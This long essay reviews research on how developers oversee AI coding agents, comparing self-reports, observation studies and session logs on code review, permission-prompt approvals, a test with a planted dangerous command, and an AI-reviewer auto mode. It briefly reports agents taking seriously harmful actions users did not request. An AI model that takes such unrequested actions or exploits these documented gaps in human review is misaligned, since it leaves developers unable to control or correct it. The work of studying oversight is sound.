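The slowdown is a poor guide to productivity today, because it was measured with tools from early 2025 and METR's 2026 follow-up pointed towards time savings, despite its selection problems. But the gap between what developers believed and what was measured is still useful evidence of how well people judge their own work, because that ability probably changes more slowly than the tools do.

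The developers reported some things accurately. On tasks with usable recordings, the slowdown was 24% based on the times they wrote down and 25% based on the length of the recordings. Their forecasts also helped predict which tasks would take longest, with correlations of about 0.6 between forecast and actual times. But they misjudged how AI affected the time their tasks took. To judge that, a developer has to know how long the same task would have taken without AI, and she never did it without AI.

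Questions about oversight often require a similar comparison. A developer who says that her reviews catch most of the agent's mistakes knows how many she found, but not how many she missed. If she found nine, the agent may have made ten or thirty. She could describe her reviews accurately and still be badly wrong about how well they work.

One participant, who maintains jsdom, wrote about the experiment on his website, domenic.me. In retrospect, he wasn't surprised that AI had slowed him down even though it felt like a speedup. He found that getting the agent to do repetitive work with as little help as possible was like a game, and more fun than writing the code himself, but he didn't think it was faster. He noticed how much time he had wasted when he reread the reports he had written on each task at the time, which were more informative than his overall impression.

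His account suggests that developers may report ease or enjoyment as speed. Some other participants also found that working with AI took less effort, and 69% kept using Cursor after the experiment. When researchers ask about enjoyment and time separately, the answers differ. *Beyond the Commit* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) surveyed developers at the bank BNY Mellon about GitHub Copilot. Of those who answered, 86% were satisfied with it, but about 60% reported saving less than an hour a week. The correlation between satisfaction and time saved was only 0.34. An interviewer who asks whether an agent "helps" could therefore get an answer about enjoyment or about time saved.

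### Half the time or a quarter?

Research on software testing comes closer to oversight, because tests are one way to check code. Beller, Gousios and colleagues (2019), in *Developer Testing in the IDE*, collected data from 2,443 developers over two and a half years, before coding agents existed. Many of them installed a plug-in that logged when they read or edited test files and when they worked on the rest of the code. When they registered a project in the plug-in, they estimated that they spent 49% of their time on tests, on average, but the logs showed 28%.

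The size and direction of the error varied. Users of the editor Eclipse typically overestimated their testing by 17 percentage points, while users of Android Studio (only 20 projects) underestimated it by 23. Users of IntelliJ were almost right on average, but only because large errors in both directions cancelled out. Researchers therefore can't correct self-reports by dividing them by 1.75, the overall ratio.

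In a talk published by Never Work in Theory (2022), Andy Zaidman, one of the researchers, offered an assumption about why developers overestimate the time they spend testing. They probably enjoy writing the product more than testing it, and a chore such as washing the dishes may seem to take up more of the day than it does. If he is right, people who find reviewing an agent's code tedious may also overestimate how long they spend on it.

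Part of the gap may come from the definition of testing. For example, the plug-in didn't count time spent trying out the program by hand, but a developer could reasonably include it in her estimate. Short records can also make an honest answer look false. Only 43% of the projects whose developers claimed to have a common type of automated test showed any sign of it in the logs. The figure was 73% among the most active users, for whom Beller and colleagues had much more data.

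The gap was wider for test-driven development, which means writing a failing test first and then the code that makes it pass. Developers claimed to use it in 574 projects, but Beller and colleagues found it in only 47, or 8% (elsewhere in the paper they put the share at 12%). Even the developer who used it most followed it for 69% of one session and not at all in most others. These developers may honestly consider themselves test-driven because they believe in the method and sometimes use it. Similarly, developers who say "I always review the agent's code" may believe in reviewing it but only do so sometimes.

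### Careful with code, less careful with commands

Self-reports can also mislead even when every answer is accurate, because a developer may be careful about one part of an agent's work and careless about another. *From Delegation to Action Approval* asked its 203 respondents how thoroughly they review an agent's code and how often they approve seven types of action without close review. These included running destructive commands, reading passwords and other secrets, and changing the settings of a live system.

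About half of the respondents said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code. Of these 105 people, 64 (61%) often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the other respondents, a difference that could be due to chance. A moderate link between reviewing code and reviewing actions is still possible. People who inspected diffs reported looking more closely at four of the seven types of action, including destructive commands.

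The 61% shows that developers' care is uneven, but it isn't a rate of misreporting, because both sets of answers are self-reports. It counts anyone who often approves at least one of seven types of action without careful review, so it is higher than the figure for any single type. Those figures range from 21% for reading secrets to 36% for using the internet or connected tools. Approving a familiar, harmless action at a glance can be sensible, and the researchers treat it as a habit, not a mistake.

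Interviewers should ask separately about the code an agent writes and the actions it takes. A developer who is asked how she checks an agent's work may describe her code reviews in detail without mentioning that she lets it run commands she hasn't read. In the online shop, she could read every changed line and still approve a command that deletes the order history, because the command doesn't appear in the diff.

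### How many developers read every line?

In METR's experiment, 75% of the 16 developers said they read every line of AI-generated code. *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (Latif, Raihan and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 116 developers in Bangladesh and found that only 25% said they did, though both figures could be accurate.

Experience may explain much of the gap. In Bangladesh, about 11% of respondents with up to seven years of programming experience said they read every line thoroughly, compared with 51% (21 of 41) of those with eight or more. METR's developers typically had over a decade of experience and were working on their own projects, which had strict standards for new code. METR's group had only 16 people, so the remaining difference between 51% and 75% could easily be due to chance.

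The answer options may matter just as much. Latif and colleagues offered one option for developers who read every line thoroughly before running the code, and a second for those who read the code but expect to miss subtle errors. Another 45% chose the second option, bringing the two groups to 70% of respondents, close to METR's 75%. A developer who reads everything quickly might have answered yes to METR's question but chosen the second option in the Bangladesh survey.

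The pattern by experience also has two possible explanations. People may read more closely after years of finding bugs, or senior developers may feel more obliged to say that they do. Latif and colleagues also observed 14 developers as each built a small web application, and they name three who read every generated file before running anything. All three had about two years of experience, which doesn't fit the survey's pattern. However, the researchers recruited the survey respondents and the observed developers separately, so nobody can check whether a particular respondent reads as much as they claim.

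METR had both claims and recordings from the same developers. In the AI-assisted tasks whose recordings it analysed, developers spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up AI output. This neither confirms nor refutes the claim that they read every line. In a two-hour task, 9% is about 11 minutes, which is enough for a short change but far too little for a long one.

Survey results about reading can also seem more reliable than they are because researchers compare them with other answers from the same people. In Bangladesh, respondents who said they read carefully also reported accepting fewer pieces of code that later turned out to have bugs. Careful reading may well prevent bugs, but people who like to think of themselves as conscientious may report both more reading and fewer bugs, so the two answers would be related even if reading made no difference. Latif and colleagues acknowledge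 this possibility.

### Two years of editor logs beside a survey

*Evolving with AI* (Sergeyuk, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared logs and opinions on a larger scale. The researchers worked with JetBrains, which makes code editors, and analysed logs from 800 devices from October 2022 to October 2024. Half of the devices belonged to people who had come to use the company's AI assistant regularly, and half to people who never used it. The researchers also asked 62 developers how AI had changed their work.

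| Aspect of work | Survey: increased / unchanged / decreased | What the logs counted | Monthly trend, AI users | Monthly trend, others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Productivity | 82% / 15% / 3% | Characters typed | +587 | +75 |
| Code quality | 48% / 42% / 10% | Debugging sessions started | No clear trend | −0.46 |
| Editing one's own code | 44% / 50% / 6% | Deletions | +102 | +7.6 |
| Use of outside code | 37% / 44% / 19% | Text pasted from outside the editor | +1 | +0.4 |
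| Switching between tasks | 26% / 53% / 21% | Returns to the editor from another window | +6.4 | −7.6 |

Sergeyuk and colleagues conclude that developers perceive little change apart from higher productivity, while the logs show that their work changed in other ways too. The contrast is clearest for editing, where half of the respondents noticed no change, but monthly deletions by AI users rose steadily and were more than 2,000 higher by the end of the period. Respondents could easily have missed such a gradual change.

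This is weaker evidence of a gap than METR's experiment, because the logs and survey answers come from different people and measure different things. Someone who types more will probably correct more typing errors, for example, without feeling that she edits her code more often. The survey answers also point in the same direction as the logs, since 27 respondents thought they edited more and only four thought they edited less. Some people in the comparison group may also have used another company's AI, so the difference between the groups isn't purely the effect of AI. Sergeyuk and colleagues describe the two sources as complementary views of different things, and the results fit that description better than the idea that the respondents were mistaken.

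### Why people misreport their own work

The simplest reason developers' accounts differ from what they do is poor memory. Developers don't usually count the diffs they open each month, so when a researcher asks, they have to estimate from what they remember. An afternoon spent on a bad bug is easier to remember than thirty uneventful approvals.

Research on phones and social media gives an idea of how large such errors can be. In a 2021 meta-analysis, Douglas Parry and colleagues pooled studies that had both logs of people's digital media use and their own estimates, and found a correlation of about 0.38 between the two. If both measures follow a bell curve, the person who reports more use in a pair actually uses more about 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

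Developers' self-reports are probably more accurate than this on some questions and no more accurate on others. A two-hour task has a clear beginning and end, and METR's participants wrote down their times soon after finishing. Permission prompts are brief, frequent and scattered through the day, like glances at a phone. A developer's estimate of how many prompts she reads properly therefore deserves much less confidence than her record of how long she spent on one task.

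A question such as "How do you review the agent's code?" also invites developers to describe a normal or ideal routine instead of everything they do. A developer may leave out the afternoon when she merged everything without reading it, and she may sincerely regard it as an exception. But if she makes such an exception every week, much of her code doesn't go through the routine she describes.

Social desirability is the tendency to give answers that make a good impression. Professional developers are supposed to check their code, so most will be tempted to exaggerate how much they check, especially when the interviewer is a colleague. An anonymous survey reduces the temptation. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, half the respondents admitted that they sometimes approved code they didn't fully understand because rewriting it would take too long.

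This bias makes admissions of shortcuts more credible than claims of diligence. The interviewee who told Dhanorkar and colleagues that he didn't care what the agent did between the plan and the result had little to gain from saying so, and neither did the interviewees who said they trusted code they couldn't judge. The finding that developers take shortcuts is therefore better supported than it would be if participants had reason to invent them, and shortcuts may be more common than the interviews suggest. This reasoning would fail in a community that admires people for running many agents and never looking at the code, because someone there might exaggerate how little they check.

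The hardest problem to fix is that people may not know why they do things. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson describe asking shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers strongly favoured the pair on the far right. When asked for their reasons, none of them mentioned the pair's position, and nearly all denied that it could have mattered. Nisbett and Wilson argue that people often explain their behaviour with a plausible theory about why someone would act that way, rather than by observing their own thinking.

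Suppose a developer says she skimmed a change because the project has good tests. That may be true, but she may have skimmed it because it was the tenth change that afternoon and thought of the tests only when somebody asked. Better memory or more honesty wouldn't help, because she believes her explanation. Nisbett and Wilson accept that people know a lot about themselves that observers don't, such as what they were paying attention to and what they intended. An interviewer can therefore trust "I was looking for changes to the payment code" more than "I skimmed because of the tests".

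### Is talk cheap?

Sociologists have argued about how much these problems matter. In *Talk Is Cheap* (2014), Colin Jerolmack and Shamus Khan criticise researchers for inferring what people do from what they say in interviews and surveys, which they call the attitudinal fallacy. They argue that behaviour depends heavily on the situation and on other people, whereas interviewees give a general account outside that situation. They recommend watching people in their everyday settings.

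The classic example of people not doing what they say comes from the 1930s, when the sociologist Richard LaPiere travelled around the United States with a Chinese couple. Only one of some 250 hotels and restaurants turned them away. When he later wrote to the same places, over 90% of those that replied said they would not accept Chinese guests. Refusing an imaginary guest in a letter is different from turning away a polite couple at the desk.

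Coding agents provide a milder example, although both the concerns and the behavior are self-reported. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, most respondents were very or extremely concerned about unsafe commands and agents with too many permissions. But people who knew of security or privacy problems with agents were more likely than others to say they often approved some type of action without close review (70% compared with 43%). This remained true after the researchers adjusted for how much and how long people had used agents. A researcher who interviewed these developers only about their concerns would probably expect those who knew of problems to review actions more carefully.

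Michèle Lamont and Ann Swidler defend interviews in *Methodological Pluralism and the Possibilities and Limits of Interviewing* (2014). They accept that interviews are a poor way to learn exactly how people behave, but argue that interviewers can find out how people classify the world, what they aspire to and what their activities mean to them, much of which an observer can't see. Interviewers can also talk to people in many settings, while someone who watches a single workplace may mistake its habits for everybody's. Lamont and Swidler think sociologists should choose the method that suits the question, rather than out of loyalty.

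For studies of coding agents, each side is right about different claims. Jerolmack and Khan's objection applies to claims about how often or how long developers do something when the only evidence is what the developers said. For example, Dhanorkar and colleagues found that developers seldom monitor agents in real time, which is a claim about frequency based entirely on interviews. Even if the finding is right, it doesn't show whether developers watch 5% of an agent's work or 25%.

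Lamont and Swidler's defence applies to what developers mean and want. Someone has to ask a developer what she counts as reviewing, for example. Interviews can also reveal reasons that nobody thought to look for. One participant in Latif and colleagues' sessions accepted code he had doubts about because he had already paid for the tokens (the units of text that AI companies charge for), and rejecting the code would have wasted them. In a log, this would have looked the same as accepting code he trusted. The researchers' questionnaire covered what people spent on AI, but not whether the cost led them to accept code they distrusted.

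An explanation like his is a good hypothesis, but Nisbett and Wilson's argument is a reason to test it. If the cost of tokens leads people to accept doubtful code, developers who pay for each token should accept more of it than those whose employers pay a fixed fee. If there is no difference, he may still have described his thoughts accurately, but the price probably does not cause the behaviour.

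Researchers can also ask about specific occasions, as Huang and colleagues did in their survey, and have developers check their answers by scrolling back through the session. A small task can sometimes replace the question. Latif and colleagues had participants explain, fix or change part of their new application, rather than only asking whether they understood it. Some went straight to the right file, while three couldn't find the code. Two of the quickest had typed hardly any of the code themselves, but they knew where everything would be because the agent had followed their team's written conventions.

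## Do watching and logging show more than asking?

Researchers who distrust developers' accounts of their own work can observe the developers or read logs instead. Both methods have produced findings that interviews could not, but they have also produced contradictions, including one about whether developers watch their agents at all.

### Did developers watch their agents?

Huang and colleagues report that all 13 developers they observed oversaw their agents during both planning and code generation. But the 17 developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed said they rarely monitored agents in real time, and most never sought out an agent's reasoning. Both studies ran in the same few months of 2025, so the tools can't have changed much between them.

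Different definitions explain much of the conflict. Dhanorkar and colleagues use "real-time monitoring" to mean following the agent during a run, for example by reading its log of actions or its reasoning. Huang and colleagues also count reading diffs and running tests as oversight, which Dhanorkar and colleagues would mostly call post hoc review. Huang and colleagues name only four of their 13 participants as following the agent's reasoning, and a fifth as closely watching its decisions. They may not have named everyone who did so, but five out of 13 is compatible with most people in the profession not monitoring agents in real time.

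Task size, the explanation Dhanorkar and colleagues suggest, is less convincing because the observed developers also gave agents small tasks. Short runs may still contribute to the conflict by making it unclear what counts as monitoring. A developer who sends a prompt and waits 40 seconds will often keep looking at the screen. An observer could record this as monitoring, while the developer could honestly tell an interviewer that she never monitors the agent.

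Reactivity, a change in behaviour caused by being observed or questioned, probably explains some of the remaining difference. A developer working alone can read her messages while the agent runs, but she is more likely to watch the agent when a researcher is on a video call with her. She also has to keep talking, and the agent's output is the easiest thing to talk about.

In a 2011 meta-analysis of 94 studies, Mark Fox, Anders Ericsson and Ryan Best examined whether thinking aloud changes how well people perform a task. People who only voiced their thoughts did about as well as people who worked silently, though they tended to take longer. Those who had to describe or explain what they were doing did better than the silent group.

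Huang and colleagues asked participants about their workflows and tasks throughout the sessions, so the developers explained a lot. If the meta-analysis result carries over to programming, they probably supervised their agents more carefully than they usually do. But the meta-analysis is about how well people do an assigned task, and doesn't show whether they would have looked away if nobody had been there. Researchers could measure this by having developers record their screens for a week and joining a random half of the sessions by video.

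### What developers asked, did and understood

Qiao and colleagues used three kinds of evidence about the ten developers who worked on the same unfamiliar web application in March 2026. They collected the prompts, sorted every moment of the screen recordings into one of 14 activities, and asked participants to explain their solutions afterwards, grading each explanation against the code the participant had produced. The combined evidence let them distinguish a developer who asked the agent to run a test from one who ran it herself.

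The ten participants spent an average of about 19% of their time watching the agent work, based on the published figures for each. That is more than "rarely", but it doesn't settle the conflict, because they were in a timed study with unfamiliar software. Qiao and colleagues also warn that being observed may have affected participants' behavior, and that someone with the agent's window open may be looking elsewhere.

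The researchers divided participants into four groups by how many automated tests their code passed and how well they understood their work.

| Tests passed / understanding | Participants | Average tests passed (of 136) | Average understanding score (of 14) | Prompts asking the agent to check its work | Time watching the agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High / high | 4 | 104.5 | 10.8 | About 17% | 24.7% |
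| High / low | 1 | 112 | 0 | 29.5% | 11.7% |
| Low / high | 1 | 31 | 10 | 6.5% | 38.0% |
| Low / low | 4 | 43.5 | 8.5 | 20.0% | 11.3% |

(The 17% follows from the other averages in the paper.)

The five people with low understanding asked the agent to check its work most often, and their two groups spent the least time running command-line tests themselves. But the four developers with low scores on both measures spent more time than any other group reviewing the agent's changes, so handing some checking to the agent did not mean they had stopped checking. The difference between 17% and 20% is small for groups of four. The five participants who understood their work best and the other five differed by at most 4.8 percentage points in the time they spent on each kind of checking.

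The two groups differed more in how much they watched the agent. Participants with high understanding watched it for about 27% of the session, and those with low understanding for about 11%. Watching may have helped participants understand the code, or those who could already follow the code may have found watching more worthwhile. Qiao and colleagues present these patterns as descriptions of ten people and make no claim about causes.

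One participant's code passed 112 tests, but the participant said, "No understanding; I didn't really look at any files." Someone who read only the prompts or counted interruptions would think this developer was careful, because the participant kept asking the agent to verify its work and stopped it nine times. Only the interview afterwards revealed how little the participant knew about the code.

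### Approving more and interrupting more

Telemetry covers far more people than any observer could. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how people's use of Claude Code changes with experience. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent act without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. Among those with 750 sessions, this rose to over 40%. However, experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. (A turn is the stretch of work between the user's prompt and the point where the agent stops.)

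Anthropic concludes that experienced users still supervise the agent, but instead of approving each action, they let it work and step in when something goes wrong. An interviewer who heard only that a developer had turned off approval prompts might have missed that the developer was still supervising.

The figures also fit less reassuring explanations. A developer who approves each action can stop a bad one by refusing it, but with auto-approve on, she has to interrupt the agent. Interruptions could rise even if she watches no more closely. Anthropic adds that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more input, and that some people may have changed a default setting that didn't suit them.

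Selection is another possible explanation. The analysis covers people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published it in February, so anyone who reached 750 sessions had to average about five a day, including weekends. People who found agents tiring to supervise had probably stopped long before that, which means the comparison is partly between different kinds of people.

Not every interruption corrects a mistake. Anthropic had its own model classify the reasons for 500,000 interruptions. In 32%, the user provided a correction or missing technical context. In 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7%, the user had received enough help to continue alone. If the 32% share also holds for experienced users, those users provide corrections or missing context during a run in about 3% of turns. The remaining turns could include both users who watched closely and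 saw nothing wrong and users who weren't watching.

Telemetry can also confirm what people say in interviews. The median turn in Claude Code lasted about 45 seconds, which matches the short runs that interviewees described to Dhanorkar and colleagues. The interviewees seem to have been right about how long agents ran, which is easier to notice than how closely they were watching the agents.

### Half of all prompts push back

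Outsiders can read the sessions in *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026), unlike those behind Anthropic's figures. The *SWE-chat* sessions come from developers who installed a tool that records their work with agents and publishes it alongside their code. The September 2026 version contains almost 18,000 sessions and 229,000 prompts from more than 700 projects.

In the sessions with Claude Code, users interrupted 4.5% of turns. In about 46% of turns, they objected after the agent had finished, for example by correcting its approach or reporting that something was still broken. Most visible correction therefore happens after the agent stops, which fits the interviews by Dhanorkar and colleagues, where post hoc review was prominent.

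Users also seem to pay particular attention to plans. In about 15% of interrupted turns, the agent's last action was to present a finished plan, although this step made up only 0.1% of all agent actions. This behavior matches what developers told interviewers about putting effort into planning.

The logs are less helpful for measuring vibe coding. Baumann and colleagues use the term for sessions in which the agent wrote more than 99% of the code the developer kept, and 41% of sessions met this definition. It measures who wrote the code, but not whether anybody read it. Of the nine developers whom Huang and colleagues describe as reviewing every change, five told the agent to make the corrections. If they typed no code themselves, their sessions would count as vibe coding. Users in vibe coding sessions objected about as often as users in other sessions, so many of them were paying some attention.

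Logs can also help show whether developers were paying enough attention, which developers may not know themselves. Baumann and colleagues ran a security scanner on the code before and after each change. Vibe-coded changes introduced 0.47 potential vulnerabilities per 1,000 lines, compared with 0.12 for code that people wrote alone. The difference may partly reflect the kinds of projects people vibe code, and a scanner can raise false alarms. But interviews could not have produced either number, because developers can't report vulnerabilities they overlooked.

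Two sets of logs can also give conflicting results. Anthropic found that Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it. In *SWE-chat*, users interrupted Claude Code more often than it asked a question, which it did in only about 3% of turns. Differences in the users, the dates and how the researchers counted questions may all have contributed.

A large sample doesn't prevent such disagreements. An earlier version of *SWE-chat*, with 6,000 sessions and 63,000 prompts, reported that users pushed back or interrupted in 44% of turns. The current version reports 50%. If the earlier prompts had been a random sample, the margin of error would have been under half a percentage point. But the number of projects has more than tripled since then, and Claude Code's share of the sessions has fallen from 85% to 69%, so the figure may have risen because different people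 using different agents joined the dataset, even if nobody changed how they work.

Baumann and colleagues also used language models to label which prompts were objections. They checked these labels against human ones, but they caution against taking the results at face value. A log records what someone typed, but a researcher or a model still has to interpret it, as with an interview transcript.

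### What a 97% approval rate can mean

The approval rate for Claude Code's permission prompts has risen to 97%, from the 93% that Anthropic reported in March 2026. Such a rate can be interpreted in many ways. Suppose three developers each receive 1,000 requests and approve 970 of them.

| Developer | Requests she should refuse | Bad requests refused | Good requests refused | Bad requests approved |
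|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads every request carefully | 30 | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| Reads nothing and refuses 3% at random | 30 | About 1 | About 29 | About 29 |
| Reads carefully now and then, with a much worse agent | 200 | 30 | 0 | 170 |

All three users approve 97% of requests, but the first catches every bad request, the second about 3% of them and the third 15%. To tell them apart, a researcher needs to know which requests they should have refused, which the approval rate doesn't show.

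Anthropic also reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, so they don't approve everything by habit. But the two rates don't show that developers read plans more carefully than commands, because perhaps 39% of plans need changes and only 3% of commands do. Users may also reject a plan they like because they want it shorter, whereas a permission prompt is mainly about whether an action is acceptable.

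The 97% also covers only the prompts that appeared, so it leaves out many decisions. As of June 2026, about half of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without asking. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips all permission prompts. Some of the people most annoyed by the prompts, who would perhaps have approved them without reading, therefore contribute little to the figure. But rules that let routine commands through should leave a larger share of unusual ones among the prompts, which makes it more surprising that people refuse so few.

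### Planting a dangerous command

Researchers can test whether people catch bad requests by planting one. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company, and the testers knew they were in a coding study. They worked in an environment set up for the study, and during each session the researchers changed the text of one permission prompt to show a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no harm because only the text had changed.

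Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused the command (95% confidence interval about 12% to 16%). Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more other prompts.

This decline is consistent with people ceasing to read as the prompts accumulate. But testers who approved prompts without reading them may also have got through more prompts, and so received more of the late commands. Randomizing the position of the dangerous command would have helped to separate these explanations, but Anthropic doesn't say whether it did so.

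Anthropic had an interest in the result. It published the test in a post defending its switch from permission prompts to auto mode, in which a second AI model does the review. Auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The post also promotes auto mode as a way to let agents run longer and get more work done, which benefits a company that sells them. Anthropic doesn't report how many harmless commands auto mode blocked in this test, so readers can't tell how much of its success came from blocking too readily. The human testers' result is still poor, however well auto mode did.

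The artificial setting could bias the result in either direction. Testers knew that someone was evaluating them, though not what for, which may have made them more careful. But they had no project of their own to lose, were probably keen to finish, and didn't know the software. A command that deletes a folder called "orders_2025" would presumably alarm the owner of an online shop, while a tester might take the folder for leftover data. Developers working on their own projects may well catch more than 13.6% of such commands, but they would have to do almost four times as well to catch half.

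The test also suggests that most refusals in ordinary use have little to do with danger. If users caught 13.6% of dangerous commands and refused nothing else, a refusal rate of 3% would mean that 22% of all requests were dangerous. That is hard to believe, since Anthropic thinks most prompts concern safe, routine commands. Developers probably refuse most often because they want the agent to do something else. So a drop in the approval rate from 97% to 90% would not necessarily mean that people were catching more dangerous commands.

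Anthropic's evidence comes from real sessions, which avoids the artificial setting. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review, 6.3% of those with manual approval included a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. However, users chose which mode to work in, and people who prefer manual approval may do riskier work. Flagged sessions are also not typical, so neither percentage measures how often such harm occurs in general.

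### Pull requests without a human review

Developers usually propose a change through a pull request, a page where colleagues can comment on the change and approve it before it becomes part of the project. In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) examined 33,596 pull requests that agents had written for popular GitHub projects and found no sign of human review in 84% of them. About 61% had no recorded review, and another 23% had reviews only from other AI agents.

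Pull requests by people often have no recorded human review either. Within the same projects, Duma and colleagues found no such review for 69.9% of agents' pull requests and 69.2% of people's. The overall 84% therefore seems to have more to do with how the projects work than with who wrote the code.

People did review agents' pull requests differently from those written by people. Among pull requests that received a review, people alone reviewed 25% of those written by people, but only 8% of those written by agents. About a quarter of people's comments on agents' pull requests were instructions to an AI, such as a request to fix something, compared with fewer than 2% of their comments on pull requests by people. A researcher who only counted human comments would miss this change from discussing code with a colleague to directing an agent.

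These records can also undercount or overcount reviews. A project's maintainer may read a change carefully and accept it without a word, which Duma and colleagues have to count as no review. The developer who ran the agent may also have read every line before opening the pull request. But the study counts a comment that says only "thanks" or "lgtm" ("looks good to me") as human review. The 84% therefore measures how rarely people leave written evidence of a review, evidence that matters to anyone who later has to establish who checked the code.

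### People and work outside the logs

Every set of logs leaves some people out. Anthropic can analyse only the use of its own products, and its study of flagged sessions covered only accounts that had agreed to let it use their data. *SWE-chat* contains sessions that developers volunteered to publish, and about 16% of those sessions come from the project behind the recording tool. Developers of a bank's private software and people who distrust logging are unlikely to appear in it. Interviewers also find these kinds of people hard to recruit, so researchers can't assume that logs fill the gaps interviews leave.

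*SWE-chat* also usually misses sessions in which a developer looks at what the agent has done, decides it is useless and abandons all of it. Baumann and colleagues point out that this makes agents look more successful than they are. The average success rating of 73 out of 100 would fall to 59 if a fifth of all sessions had ended this way and deserved a zero. The gap also makes developers look more accepting than they are, because these are the sessions in which they rejected all of the agent's work.

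Logs can also exaggerate how much people are involved. Anthropic estimates that 73% of the actions agents take through its public API appear to have a person involved in some way. When the company checked by hand, it found that its model had sometimes labeled actions as having human involvement when they had none. But it couldn't see any later review in its customers' systems.

Reactivity also persists when nobody is sitting beside the developer. People in *SWE-chat* know that strangers can read their prompts, and some may take more care or keep an embarrassing session private. Anthropic's customers are less likely to think about being studied while they work, because the company collects telemetry in the background, but nobody can ask them what they were thinking.

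Researchers could combine the methods by asking about a decision immediately after it appears in the log. After a small random share of approvals, a coding agent could ask the user what the command they just approved was going to do. Wrong answers would be good evidence that people were approving commands they hadn't read or understood. But anyone asked once would probably read the next few commands more carefully, so researchers should use only each person's first answer.

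## How quickly do findings go out of date?

Interviews, observations and logs describe people using the tools that existed when researchers collected the data. Coding agents can change a lot before a study is published, and they keep changing while people cite it. The date of data collection is therefore a better guide than the publication year to how current the findings are.

### The lag between fieldwork and publication

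Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed developers in July and August 2025 and published in June 2026. Between the interviews and publication, 11 newer models appeared in METR's regularly updated measurements, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. A model's time horizon is how long a human expert would take to do a task that an agent running on the model completes about half the time.

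Eight of the 13 developers whom Huang and colleagues observed used Claude Sonnet 4, and five used GPT-5 (some used both). METR put GPT-5's time horizon at about two hours and 17 minutes, then raised the estimate by 55% when it enlarged its set of tasks from 170 to 228 (METR, 2026). *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated the measurements in November with much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

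At that rate, task length grows by a factor of 2^(m/3.6) in m months. The table applies this formula to three studies.

| Study | Fieldwork | Published | Lag | Growth in task length during the lag | Growth by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | August–October 2025 | December 2025 | 2–4 months | 1.5–2.2 times | 15–22 times |
| Dhanorkar and colleagues | July–August 2025 | June 2026 | 10–11 months | 7–8 times | 22–26 times |
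| *From Delegation to Action Approval* | August–September 2026 | November 2026 | 2–3 months | 1.5–1.8 times | 1.8–2.2 times |

These growth factors are fairly robust. When ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people, the doubling time always changed by less than 10%. A 10% error in the doubling time, in either direction, would put growth during the lag for Dhanorkar and colleagues between about 6 and 10.5 times. The time horizons of individual models are much less certain, because a systematic error in the human times could change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

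Quick publication keeps a study current for only a few months, as the last column shows. Revisions can also make the data look newer than they are. The current version of Huang and colleagues' paper cites 2026 research, but all of its observations and survey answers are from 2025.

Oversight may not have changed in proportion to the sevenfold increase in task length, or at all. METR's tasks are mostly self-contained, and a computer can check the results, which is rarely true of a whole day's work at a software company. Progress has been slower on work that requires judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, its staff judged none of the designs useful.

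### More users and different tasks

The people who use agents have changed too. *Agents on a leash* (2026), from the programming question-and-answer website Stack Overflow, reports that 59% of respondents used AI agents at work in April 2026, compared with 31% in the website's 2025 survey. Daily use rose from 14% to 37%. If nobody stopped using agents, almost half of the April users (28 of every 59) had started since the 2025 survey. A finding about the typical user can therefore go out of date even if no developer changes how they work.

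The exact size of the increase is uncertain. The first survey had 49,000 respondents, according to Tech Brew (2025), and the second had 1,100. A rise of 28 percentage points is too large to be due to chance in samples of that size. However, Our World in Data points out that people choose whether to take Stack Overflow's surveys, and that frequent users of the site are more likely to see them. The share of respondents who used no AI at all also rose, from 14% to 21%, which suggests that the two surveys may have reached different kinds of people.

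Existing users have also been giving agents different work. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. The share of sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%, while the share spent operating software, including deploying and monitoring it, rose from 14% to 21%. The combined share for writing and data analysis rose from about 10% to 20%. People may still be debugging as much as before, because the number of debugging sessions would have stayed the same if total sessions had grown by 74%.

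The oversight an agent needs depends on the task. Someone who asks an agent to fix a bug can read the diff afterwards. If she asks it to move an online shop to a new server, there may be no diff, and a mistake could take the shop offline before she has anything to review. If users keep giving agents more work of this second kind, studies that focus on code review will describe a shrinking part of the job.

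### When a company changes the default

Companies can also change how people supervise agents almost overnight. On 14 August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on several plans. Earlier studies describe users approving commands one at a time, but people on the new default no longer normally do this. The finding that people overlook dangerous commands as prompts pile up now applies to fewer users.

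Manual approval hasn't disappeared completely. Users who had pinned another setting kept it, and enterprise customers had to opt in to auto mode at first. Claude Code also returns to manual approval if auto mode blocks three actions in a row or 20 in one session.

Many users had stopped approving every action before the default changed. By June 2026, 62% of users had at some point turned off all permission prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for commands. About half had a rule that let some commands run without asking, and that share was growing by roughly five percentage points every five weeks. If that pace continued, a survey that took five months to publish would understate the share by more than 20 points when it appeared.

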